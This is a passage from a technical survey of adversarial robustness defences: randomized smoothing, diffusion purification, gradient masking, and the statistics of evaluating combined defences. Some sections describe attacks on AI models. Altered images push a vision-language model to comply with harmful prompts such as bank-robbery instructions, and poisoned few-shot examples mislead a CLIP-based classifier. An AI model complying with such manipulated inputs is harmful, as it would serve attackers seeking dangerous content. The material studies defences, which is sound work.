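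The type of normalization also matters. Batch normalization rescales a network's internal values using averages over many images. In mixed pretraining these averages come from clean and noisy images together, but in fine-tuning they come from clean images only. Certified accuracy at 0.25 was 12.3% with batch normalization and 71.4% with layer normalization, which computes the averages separately for each image. Base accuracy was about 98% with either, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the problem.

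Qiu and colleagues say that their method avoids the usual loss of standard accuracy, but the 98.0% is for the base classifier, which has no certificate. The smoothed classifier, which has one, correctly classified at most 90.2% of unaltered images, and 77.3% at the stronger noise needed for a radius of 1.0.

Their certified accuracies are also hard to reconcile. Their main comparison with other methods lists 80.1% at a radius of 0.25 for what appears to be the same procedure that gave 71.4% above. That is higher than even the 77.6% they report for mixed noise in both stages. The 71.4% figure is safer for judging clean fine-tuning because it comes from a direct comparison with the alternatives.

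### When does an ordinary pretrained encoder help?

Many practitioners will start from a public encoder pretrained without smoothing in mind. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, tested one such encoder, a CLIP image encoder that OpenAI had pretrained on 400 million images and captions from the web. They fine-tuned it on noisy images and compared it with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on noisy images.

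The ResNet's noise level was fixed at 0.25, and CLIP's was then chosen so that CLIP's smoothed accuracy was at least as high as the ResNet's. The average radius covers only correctly classified images.

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy, from scratch | Accuracy, CLIP | Average radius, from scratch | Average radius, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 61.0% | 61.2% | 0.625 | 1.482 |
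| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 75.4% | 80.6% | 0.518 | 0.593 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 39.0% | 41.8% | 0.482 | 0.767 |

CLIP helped most on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes with very few labels. Part of that gain comes directly from stronger noise. With 10,000 noisy copies per image, the radius is limited to about 0.8 at $\sigma=0.25$, so CLIP could reach an average of 1.482 only at a higher noise level. The gain is still real, because CLIP kept the same accuracy under that noise. But CLIP also has a different and more powerful architecture than ResNet-18, so the comparison does not show how much pretraining contributed. Average radius can also hide poor results on hard images, as Sun and colleagues showed.

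CLIP's features worked much worse when they weren't adapted to noise. On STL-10, Liu and colleagues measured a smoothed accuracy of 39.0% when they froze the encoder and trained only a linear layer on noisy images, compared with 61.2% for full fine-tuning on noisy images. Full fine-tuning on clean images gave 35.8%, which fits the results of Qiu's group, whose network also failed when neither stage included noise.

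### One network or two?

On CIFAR-10, pretraining on noisy images and two-stage denoising give similar results. Every system in the table was also trained on ImageNet, except the contrastive method, which used only CIFAR-10 images.

| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and fine-tuned transformer (Carlini and colleagues) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Denoising masked autoencoder, base | 79.2% | 64.6% | 47.3% | 36.1% |
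| The same, with further pretraining on CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 67.1% | 49.7% | 37.7% |
| Mixed-noise pretraining, main result | 80.1% | 62.5% | 45.1% | 31.6% |
| Contrastive pretraining across noise levels | 73.4% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 39.2% |

Fifty more epochs of pretraining on CIFAR-10 images raised the autoencoder's results by 1.6 to 2.5 points and put it slightly ahead of the diffusion system at every radius. Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned denoising system is about level with the autoencoder at radius 0.25 and about two points ahead at 1.0. The contrastive method's figures come from 500 test images, so its lead over the autoencoder at 1.0 could be due to chance.

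A single network is much faster to certify. Lei and colleagues used a 90-million-parameter network to certify an ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies in 6 seconds. Diffusion denoised smoothing took about 39 times as long on the same processor. The base autoencoder is almost the same size and also needs only one pass per copy, so it should take about as long as Lei and colleagues' network.

Pretraining on noisy images shifts computation to training. Wu and Ye's group pretrained their networks for 1,100 to 1,600 passes through ImageNet, while Carlini's group downloaded theirs. Two-stage denoising is therefore less work for someone who wants to certify a few images with public models. Pretraining is worthwhile when many users share one network or a system has to certify many images.

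Diffusion models also handle every noise level without retraining, whereas the main autoencoder results use a separately fine-tuned network for each level. Separate networks may be unnecessary. When Wu, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned one network on CIFAR-10 with noise levels drawn from 0 to 0.75, it stayed within about a point of the dedicated networks at levels of 0.25 and 0.5. Similarly, Lei's largest ImageNet network, fine-tuned only at $\sigma=1.0$, reached 60.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 when tested with weaker noise, compared with 64.0% for the network fine-tuned at that weaker level.

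### Smoothing an encoder against poisoned examples

Smoothing can also protect a classifier against altered training examples. In few-shot classification, a user gives a pretrained model a few labelled examples per class, and the model compares new images with them. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who alters some of these examples. Their classifier uses CLIP to measure how close a new image is to the examples and to a text description of each class. It discards the largest and smallest distances in each class and averages the rest, which limits the influence of a few altered examples.

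To obtain a guarantee against more altered examples, they smooth the encoder by averaging its features over noisy copies of an image. If every feature vector has length 1, changing an image by an l2 length of $r$ moves the exact average by at most

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}.$$

In their tests, $\sigma$ was 1 and $r$ was 0.1, so an attacker could move an example's features by no more than 0.08. The guarantee covers changes of at most 0.1 to each of a limited number of labelled examples, but not changes to the image being classified.

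With ten examples in each of five classes from a subset of ImageNet, the unsmoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 92% against three altered examples and 0% against five. Its certificate covered arbitrary changes to those examples, a much stronger attack than changes within the 0.1 limit. Under that limit, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 20% against five altered examples, or 62% with a diffusion denoiser. These percentages come from only 50 test images, which took 51 seconds to certify without the denoiser and about an hour with it.

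The proof applies to the exact average, but Lai and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 noisy copies. The estimate can typically be off by as much as 0.03, which is large compared with a bound of 0.08, and their algorithm does not account for this error. Unlike Cohen's procedure, it therefore does not give a certificate with a stated confidence level.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies image features at test time. The method keeps large encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP 2 frozen, and its tests cover ImageNet classification and image-text matching.

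### Certifying the answers of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. Randomized smoothing needs a fixed set of classes to count votes, but such a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* solves this by using a second model, the judge, to assign each answer to a class. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", the possible commands for a robot, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The system adds noise to the image, keeps the prompt fixed and counts how often the judge assigns each class.

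The certificate covers l2 changes to the image within the radius, but no change to the prompt, even a single word. It applies to the majority verdict, not to each answer, so the model may still give a harmful answer to some noisy copies or to the original image.

The judge can make mistakes. Suppose that there are two classes and the judge gets each wrong with the same probability $e$, below one half. If a share $q$ of its verdicts is "harmless", the true share of harmless answers is

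$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

For example, with $q=0.90$ and $e=0.05$, $p$ is about 0.94. Whenever $q$ is above one half, $p$ is at least as large as $q$, so using $q$ in Cohen's formula is safe even when $e$ is unknown.

This argument depends on the errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose a judge labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge will still label 56% of them harmless, and with enough samples the system will certify that verdict. The certificate would be valid for the judge's verdict even though most of the answers are harmful.

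The experiments used prompts that ask for harmful content, such as instructions for a bank robbery. Earlier researchers had shown that an altered image can make a model comply with such prompts. The group smoothed LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, at $\sigma=0.5$, and used Gemma 2 as the judge. The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. For at least one prompt, the system could not certify a harmless response because the model mostly complied even without an attack.

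Each vote requires a whole written answer, so the number of samples matters even more than in image classification. With 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000, the average radius was about half as large and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. On four data-centre processors, certification took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds with 100, and 38 seconds with 1,000.

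## Why do tests of combined defences overstate robustness?

A certificate holds against any attack, but most combined defences have none, so researchers can only measure their robustness by attacking them. A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Each part added to a classifier can make an attack fail without making the classifier stronger. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested 49 published deterministic models with AutoAttack. All but one were less robust than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30.

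### Hidden gradients

Most strong attacks, including PGD, follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. In gradient masking, this gradient is zero, inaccurate or very noisy even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit. The attack fails to find them, and the tester counts the image as robust.

For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD, the standard attack, then stays at its starting point, and the defence appears almost perfect. But an attacker who can shift each value by 8 levels can push any pixel across a rounding boundary. This changes the value the classifier receives by 16, twice the largest change that could reach it without the defence.

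A network can also mask its gradients without any added part. It computes a score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For the usual loss, $-\log p_y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it pushes $p_y$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One of the networks that Croce and Hein tested had a standard accuracy of 81.30% and still had 79.67% under an attack on this loss. With all four attacks in AutoAttack, its accuracy was 40.22%. Simply dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective against it. AutoAttack avoids the problem by also using a loss in which the scale cancels out,

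$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores.

### Randomness and cost

A randomized defence behaves slightly differently each time it runs, so the gradient from one run may be of little use for attacking the next. Croce and Hein tested a defence that combined randomization with adversarial training and had a reported robust accuracy of 52.8%. When they averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each step of the attack, accuracy fell to 26.3%. In the same study, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no added randomness, had a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The combined defence had looked better than adversarial training alone but was probably worse, although the two networks also differed in other ways.

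Defences that need a lot of computation cause a different problem, because to compute an exact gradient in the usual way, the attacker has to store the intermediate results of every operation. If a defence runs a denoising network 100 times in a row, the attack needs roughly 100 times as much memory as for one run. Testers without that much memory take fewer attack steps, use fewer images or approximate the gradient. The reported robustness then partly reflects the limits of the tester's hardware, and a determined attacker may have better hardware.

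### Averaging and approximating

The standard correction for randomness is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Write $F(x;\omega)$ for the output of the defence when it draws the random numbers $\omega$. The attacker runs the defence $K$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(F(x;\omega),y)\big] \approx \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(F(x;\omega_k),y).$$

Each step then raises the loss on average, not just for one draw. With $K=20$, a common choice, the attack costs 20 times as much. (Against a smoothed classifier, the attacker should also average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, as SmoothAdv does.)

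For steps without a useful gradient, testers use backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let $g$ be such a step, for example the rounding above, and $f$ the classifier behind it. The attacker runs the real $g$ to get the prediction, but computes the gradient as if $g$ had left the image unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u),y)\,\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

In the rounding example, this gives PGD a direction to follow again. If $g$ changes the image too much for this shortcut, the attacker can train a network to imitate $g$ and use that network's gradients instead. With either method, an attack may still fail because the approximation is poor.

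Athalye and colleagues made both corrections widely known in 2018, when they showed that many recent defences relied on masked gradients. Testers began to use adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences. Several of the teams behind these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but the attacks they chose were too weak. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that new attacks tailored to each defence broke many of the thirteen.

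### Diffusion purification

Adversarial purification uses a generative model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Its appeal is that neither model needs training against attacks. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the possibly attacked image.
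2. Run a diffusion model for many steps to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result.

The noise DiffPure adds has to be strong enough to mask the attack but weak enough to leave the object recognizable. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise grows, but this does not guarantee the right label for any particular image. Unlike denoised smoothing, DiffPure classifies a single purified image and provides no certificate of robustness.

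Earlier work tested purifiers with approximate gradients or gradient-free attacks because full gradients needed too much memory. Nie and colleagues tried to solve this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only a constant amount of memory. Tested this way, their purifier, DiffPure, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, as quoted in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025). That was up to 5.4 points higher than the accuracy of competing adversarially trained networks.

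The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice only as accurate as the program that solves the equation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) therefore differentiated through the defence directly. When this needed too much memory, they computed the gradients through a copy of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, then tested the attacked images on the full defence. They re-tested three purifiers based on diffusion or a closely related method, and DISCO, which restores images with a different kind of network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

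| Defence | Attack with BPDA | Attack with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0% |

The figures for DiffPure and GDMP come from shortened copies, so exact gradients might lower them further. Even so, GDMP and ADP did worse than Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarial training, which kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack.

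Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using PGD with averaging and computed the gradients in two ways. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% when they differentiated through the shortened copy. The defence was the same both times, so the extra 27.5 points of apparent robustness came from the adjoint method's inaccurate gradients.

AutoAttack didn't reveal the weakness either, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, about 17 points more than PGD with averaging did. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Its own attack saves memory by computing gradients through the denoising process one segment at a time. A high AutoAttack score is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a purifier than for an adversarially trained network.

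Inaccurate gradients can even make a harmful addition look useful. Lee and Kim tested SODEF, which extends an existing robust classifier with a block that solves a differential equation. The classifier's robust accuracy was 53.69% without the block. Adding the block appeared to raise it to 57.76% when they used adjoint gradients, but it actually fell to 49.28% when they used full ones.

### How much of the remaining robustness is real?

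Liu and Wei tested how much of a purifier's robustness remains when the attacker knows which random numbers the purifier will draw. They fixed the noise so that they attacked and tested exactly the same function.

| Dataset and limit | Fresh noise, no averaging | Fresh noise, averaging | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

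They conclude that most of the reported robustness came from gradient masking, but that some of it is real, since an ordinary network keeps no accuracy at 8/255. Liu and Wei report that other researchers tested DiffPure with its randomness under control and measured only 16.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Averaging over noise draws doesn't solve the problem because the noise affects the purified image far more than the attack does. With fresh noise, purified versions of the same CIFAR-10 image lay at an l2 distance of about 3.3 from their average. With fixed noise, purification shrank the set of slightly altered images around the original from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24. The best attacks for two different noise draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack for the noise actually used to only 0.17. Liu and Wei's model predicts that attacks closer to the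 best one, perhaps from averaging over many more draws, would lower accuracy further.

The shrinking under fixed noise explains the real part of the protection. If the purifier squeezes all the images an attacker can reach into a smaller region, that region is less likely to cross a decision boundary. Liu and Wei varied the amount of noise and the denoising method, and robustness rose steadily with the amount of shrinking, from 0.1% to 43%. Purification moved attacked images further from the clean images, from an average l2 distance of about 1.1 to 3.6, although its developers had supposed that it returned them to the originals. This probably helps explain why BPDA does badly here, since it relies on the purifier leaving the image nearly unchanged.

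The fixed-noise figures should not replace the others, because they assume that the attacker can predict the purifier's noise. Accuracy against such an attacker is 23.7%, but a deployed purifier can draw fresh noise that no attacker sees in advance. Against an attacker who cannot predict the noise, this purifier's accuracy is at most 59.3%, and nobody knows how much a better attack would lower it. Fresh noise helps less if the attacker can submit the same image many times, because the attack only has to succeed on one draw.

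The best case for real robustness comes from purifiers that use no randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed ImageNet photographs and reconstructed them before classification. They attacked these systems using full gradients, BPDA, and a network trained to imitate the compressor. One compressor, CRDR, has a setting for how realistic its reconstructions look. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 classifying these reconstructions kept 16.3% accuracy at low realism and 34.5% at high realism. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic invented detail obscures the attack, and that gradient masking does not explain the difference.

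Their result is plausible but not yet well established. By default, their attacks took only 10 steps, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's main experiments. They also point out that Lee and Kim, who proposed an improved purifier, tested it only with the attack that had broken the earlier ones. Someone may still find a better attack on realistic compression. The 34.5% is also far below the roughly 60% that a large adversarially trained network keeps at the same limit.

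Work from 2026 mostly supports the sceptics. *TARO* (2026) tests two diffusion purifiers with DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes instead of fine-grained ones. Both purifiers fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while a new purifier introduced in *TARO* held up better. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so these results are not directly comparable with results at 8/255. They still count against the hope that purifiers would resist unfamiliar attacks because they are not trained on any particular one.

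Keeping the purifier secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on one purifier and tried them on others they treated as unknown. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. The attacker knew the classifier, which all the systems shared, so the success rate might be lower if the classifier were also secret.

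Purifiers can still beat simpler preprocessing. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed purifiers in front of a vision-language model that chooses products on a web page. The attacker could change one product photo by up to 64/255, a visible amount.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
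| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with stronger noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The purifiers kept a large lead, but each figure comes from only 60 pages, and the attack averaged over two noise draws per step. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the purifiers' results against an informed attacker as upper bounds. The first purifier's 30-point drop also shows that testing with an unaware attacker can be very misleading.

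### Why RobustBench excludes these defences

RobustBench compares models under one fixed test, which can only be fair if the test works about equally well on all of them. Croce and colleagues therefore admit a classifier only if it meets three conditions:

- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** Otherwise attacks that follow gradients fail, and the tester has to design an approximation for each defence.
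- **It uses no randomness when it makes a prediction.** Averaging often works but is sometimes not enough. The prediction for a given image can also change between runs, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
- **It runs no optimization loop when it makes a prediction.** Differentiating through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and testers usually need a hand-made loss for each defence.

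DiffPure breaks the second rule. So does randomized smoothing, but Croce and colleagues direct their criticism at defences without certificates and acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help to prove it. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard by keeping out good defences, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test. According to the RobustBench website, adaptive attacks cannot be that test, because an attack tailored to one defence is by definition not standardized.

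Lee and Kim's results support the exclusion, since AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robustness by about 17 points. But the rules miss some cases, such as MeanSparse, whose gradients were hidden. RobustBench therefore accepts results from outside attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy. AutoAttack also warns users when its result looks unreliable.

Better measurements of attacks can also help. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same models and scores each by how close it comes to the best result among them. This comparison exposes weak attacks and faulty implementations, but it cannot show that the best known attack is strong enough, so a defence that withstands every attack in the collection may still be weak.

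### Simpler models shrink too

Adversarially trained networks have usable gradients and no randomness, but their early results were also too high. An attack with 1,000 restarts lowered the accuracy of Hendrycks and colleagues' pretrained network from 57.4% to 52.9%, though Carmon and colleagues note that it covered only a tenth of the test set, or 1,000 images. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 1.6 points, so part of the 4.5-point drop may be due to chance.

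AutoAttack gives a more reliable comparison because it covers all 10,000 test images. The table shows Croce and Hein's published results for the three 2019 models trained with extra data and two trained without it. They list the model of Uesato and colleagues under its other lead author, Alayrac.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 59.53% |
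| Uesato and colleagues, unlabelled images | 86.46% | 56.30% | 56.03% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial pretraining | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% |
| TRADES, no extra data | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues, no extra data | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of four of the five models fell by about 2.5 to 3.4 points from the reported figures. The model of Uesato and colleagues lost only 0.27 points because they had already tested it with the much stronger MultiTargeted attack. Under their ordinary twenty-step PGD attack, it had 63.65% robust accuracy, slightly more than Carmon and colleagues reported for their model, but under AutoAttack it was 3.5 points behind. Comparing ordinary PGD results would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

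The benefit of extra data largely survived AutoAttack, because the models trained without extra data lost about as much accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' model beat TRADES by 7.1 points in their own tests and by 6.5 under AutoAttack. The lead of Hendrycks and colleagues' pretrained network over Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 11.6 points to 10.9. But the pretrained network was only 1.8 points better than TRADES, a stronger baseline that also used no extra data.

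## How can the contribution of each part of a combined defence be measured?

Researchers have to train and test versions of the system with parts left out to measure how much each part contributes, because a strong attack or a certificate gives only one accuracy for the whole defence. A defence with two parts needs four versions: one with neither part, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

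### Comparing four systems

Write $A_0$ for the accuracy with neither part, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the accuracies with one part alone, and $A_{12}$ for the accuracy with both. The interaction between the parts is

$$I = A_{12} - A_1 - A_2 + A_0.$$

The interaction between two parts of a defence is zero when their combined gain equals the sum of their separate gains. It is negative when the combined gain is smaller than that sum and positive when it is larger.

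Salman and colleagues ran all four versions for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, where the parts were pretraining and unlabelled images. Huang and colleagues did the same for adversarial training on ImageNet. They took a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) from DINOv3, a family of vision models pretrained without labels, and fine-tuned each for 100 epochs. In the table, their part 1 is feature alignment, which trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features, and their part 2 is 4 million generated images.

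| System and test | Neither | Part 1 | Part 2 | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, certified at l2 0.25 | 73% | 80% | 80% | 81% | −6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, l-infinity 4/255 | 49.40% | 51.77% | 54.34% | 56.42% | −0.29 |
| ViT-B/16, l-infinity 4/255 | 51.62% | 52.95% | 54.88% | 55.53% | −0.68 |
| ViT-B/16, l2 2.0 | 53.26% | 55.41% | 50.75% | 55.81% | +2.91 |

In the smoothing experiment, two parts of the defence each added 7 points when used alone, but only 8 points when used together. For ConvNeXt-B, the separate gains were 2.37 and 4.94 points, and the combined gain was 7.02, close to their sum of 7.31.

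Papers often report an ablation study instead, which removes one part at a time from the finished system. For smoothing, this would show a gain of one point each for pretraining and unlabelled images, although together they add eight. Adding each part to the basic system would show a gain of seven points each. A compromise is to average each part's gain over both orders, which gives four points each. These averages, known in game theory as Shapley values, always sum to the total gain. For ConvNeXt-B the order hardly matters, since alignment adds 2.37 points without the generated images and 2.08 with them. Each added part doubles the number of systems needed for the full comparison, from eight for three parts to sixteen for four.

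### What does a shortfall mean?

A negative interaction does not prove that two parts do the same job. Once pretraining has corrected an error, unlabelled images cannot correct it again, so even unrelated parts will usually fall short of the sum. A fairer standard may be that each part removes a fixed share of the errors, whatever else is in the system. With $E$ for the error rates, the expected error with both parts is then

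$$E_{12} = \frac{E_1 E_2}{E_0}.$$

For ConvNeXt-B this predicts an accuracy of 56.48%, against a measured 56.42%, so the shortfall almost disappears. For smoothing it predicts 85%, still four points above the measured 81%. Some of the overlap in the smoothing result seems real, though the short fine-tuning with unlabelled images may also have limited the combined system.

Training results also vary by chance. Huang and colleagues trained each network in these comparisons three times. Their standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.3 points for the ConvNeXt-B interaction of −0.29, so that result is compatible with no interaction. For ViT-B/16 the standard error is about 0.16, so the interaction of −0.68 is probably real, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

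The last row of the table shows that an interaction can change sign with the threat model. Under an l2 attack, which none of these networks trained against, the generated images alone lowered the transformer's accuracy by 2.5 points, but adding them to alignment raised it slightly. The standard error is about 0.8 points, so the positive interaction is unlikely to be chance. A claim that two parts "complement each other" therefore needs to state the norm and the perturbation limit, as a reported accuracy does.

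Replacing a part can reveal more than removing it. Alignment might help only because it gives the network an additional target. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the diffusion model's features with those of DINOv3, CLIP and a masked autoencoder. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even when they reduced the weight of the alignment term from 1.2 to 0.1, so not all good features work. They suggest that the replacement models failed because they were not trained to remove noise, but these models also differ from a diffusion model in other ways.

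### Sampling error

Each accuracy comes from a limited number of test images, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and about 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The table applies this at an accuracy of 70%. The last two columns assume that each system has its own random sample of images.

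| Test images per system | One accuracy | Difference between two | Interaction of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | ±4.0 points | ±5.6 points | ±7.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±4.0 points | ±5.7 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±1.3 points | ±1.8 points |

Salman and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so sampling error cannot explain an interaction of −6 points. Rounding cannot explain it either, because rounding the four figures to whole percentages can shift the result by at most two points. In an unpaired comparison on 512 images, the same interaction would have been indistinguishable from zero.

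Test samples of 512 images are nevertheless common for diffusion purifiers. Lee and Kim attacked these purifiers with 200 steps and averaged 20 noise draws at each step, which takes 4,000 gradients per image. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proposed a purifier that adds strong noise to the regions the classifier attends to most and weak noise elsewhere. They cut the time and memory it needed by about 90%, but still tested its robustness on 512 images because adaptive attacks take so much computation.

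Both groups repeated their tests and reported the spread, but the spread captures only part of the uncertainty. Lee and Kim's figure for DiffPure is 46.84%, with a standard deviation of 1.44 points over five runs. All five runs used the same 512 images, so the deviation reflects only the randomness of the attack and the purifier. The choice of images adds a standard error of 2.2 points, which more runs on the same images would not reduce.

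### Why the same images help

Testing every system on the same images removes much of this error. Some images are hard for every classifier, and a sample with many of them lowers all the accuracies together without changing the differences much. Only the images on which two systems disagree carry information about which is better. If $b$ images are right only with the new part and $c$ only without it, the gain and its standard error are

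$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose adding a part raises accuracy from about 70% to 73% on 512 images, correcting $b=25$ errors and introducing $c=10$ new ones. The gain is 2.9 points with a 95% range of ±2.3, so it is probably real. If the systems with and without the part had been tested on separate samples of 512 images, the range would have been ±5.5 points, and the same gain could easily have been due to chance.

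The method extends to four systems. Each system scores 1 on an image if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the formula for $I$ combines the four scores for that image. The average of the combined scores over all images is the interaction, and their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$ is its standard error. Calculating the standard error requires each system's result on every image, which a table of accuracies does not contain. Salman and colleagues published their certification logs along with their code, so anyone can do the calculation for their networks.

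### The best of many models

Testing many models and reporting the best one inflates the result, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose a team trains 100 networks that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their measured accuracies differ only because of independent sampling error. On average, the best score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high, which is 1.1 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 5.1 with 512. If the networks are tested on the same images, sampling error contributes less to this bias because they make many of the same mistakes, but random differences between training runs add to the bias.

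Salman and colleagues' detailed results contain a likely example. Four of their networks had the same noise level, attack limit and number of attack steps, and differed only in how many noisy copies of each image the attack used during training.

| Noisy copies in training | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 71% |

More copies should make the training attack stronger, so there is no obvious reason for four to do better than eight, and some of the 74% network's lead is probably luck. That network appears to be the source of the 73% in the paper's main table, which seems to round differently.

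Picking the best result also distorts comparisons if researchers try more settings for one system than for another. Salman and colleagues tried several hundred settings for SmoothAdv alone and probably about 80 for the system with both parts. But the bias grows very slowly with the number of attempts, so this imbalance explains less than one point of the six-point shortfall.

The standard remedy is to choose settings on separate validation images and use the test images once, at the end. Another is to choose them on a different dataset. Huang and colleagues picked the weight of their alignment term with a small search on CIFAR-100 and kept it for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the results on those two datasets did not influence the choice.

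### Equal data, size and computation

The four systems should differ only in the parts under test. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, for instance, much of the apparent benefit of unlabelled images came with a network three times as deep. Differences in computation are easier to overlook. Alignment lengthens training on ImageNet by about 13%, so a strict control would train the network without alignment for that much longer. Generated images also require computation outside the classifier's own training, to train the generator and run it 4 million times.

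Comparing the four systems does not show the effect of anything they all share. Every network in the ImageNet table began with DINOv3 weights, so the table does not show how much pretraining contributed. Huang and colleagues provide a separate comparison for ViT-B/16.

| Starting weights | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.06% | 50.24% |
| DINOv3 | 54.88% | 55.53% |

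Alignment alone added 2.18 points and pretraining alone added 6.82, but together they added 7.47, less than the 9.00-point sum of their separate gains. The DINOv3 networks in this table were also trained on generated images, and Huang and colleagues do not say whether the networks with random starting weights were too. If they were not, some of the 6.82-point gain is due to the images rather than to pretraining.

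A single named method can also combine several changes. TRADES differs from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues in both the loss that the attacker raises and the loss that the network minimizes. To separate the two effects, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a missing combination, which uses the attack from TRADES with the training loss of Mądry and colleagues. The benchmark covers 229 models and lists training time next to accuracy, so readers can compare each gain with the training time it required. It also measures how often random changes to an input alter the prediction. Training methods aimed at random changes kept more standard accuracy than adversarial training but were less robust to attacks, which testing with random changes alone would not reveal.

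### What a certificate covers in a layered system

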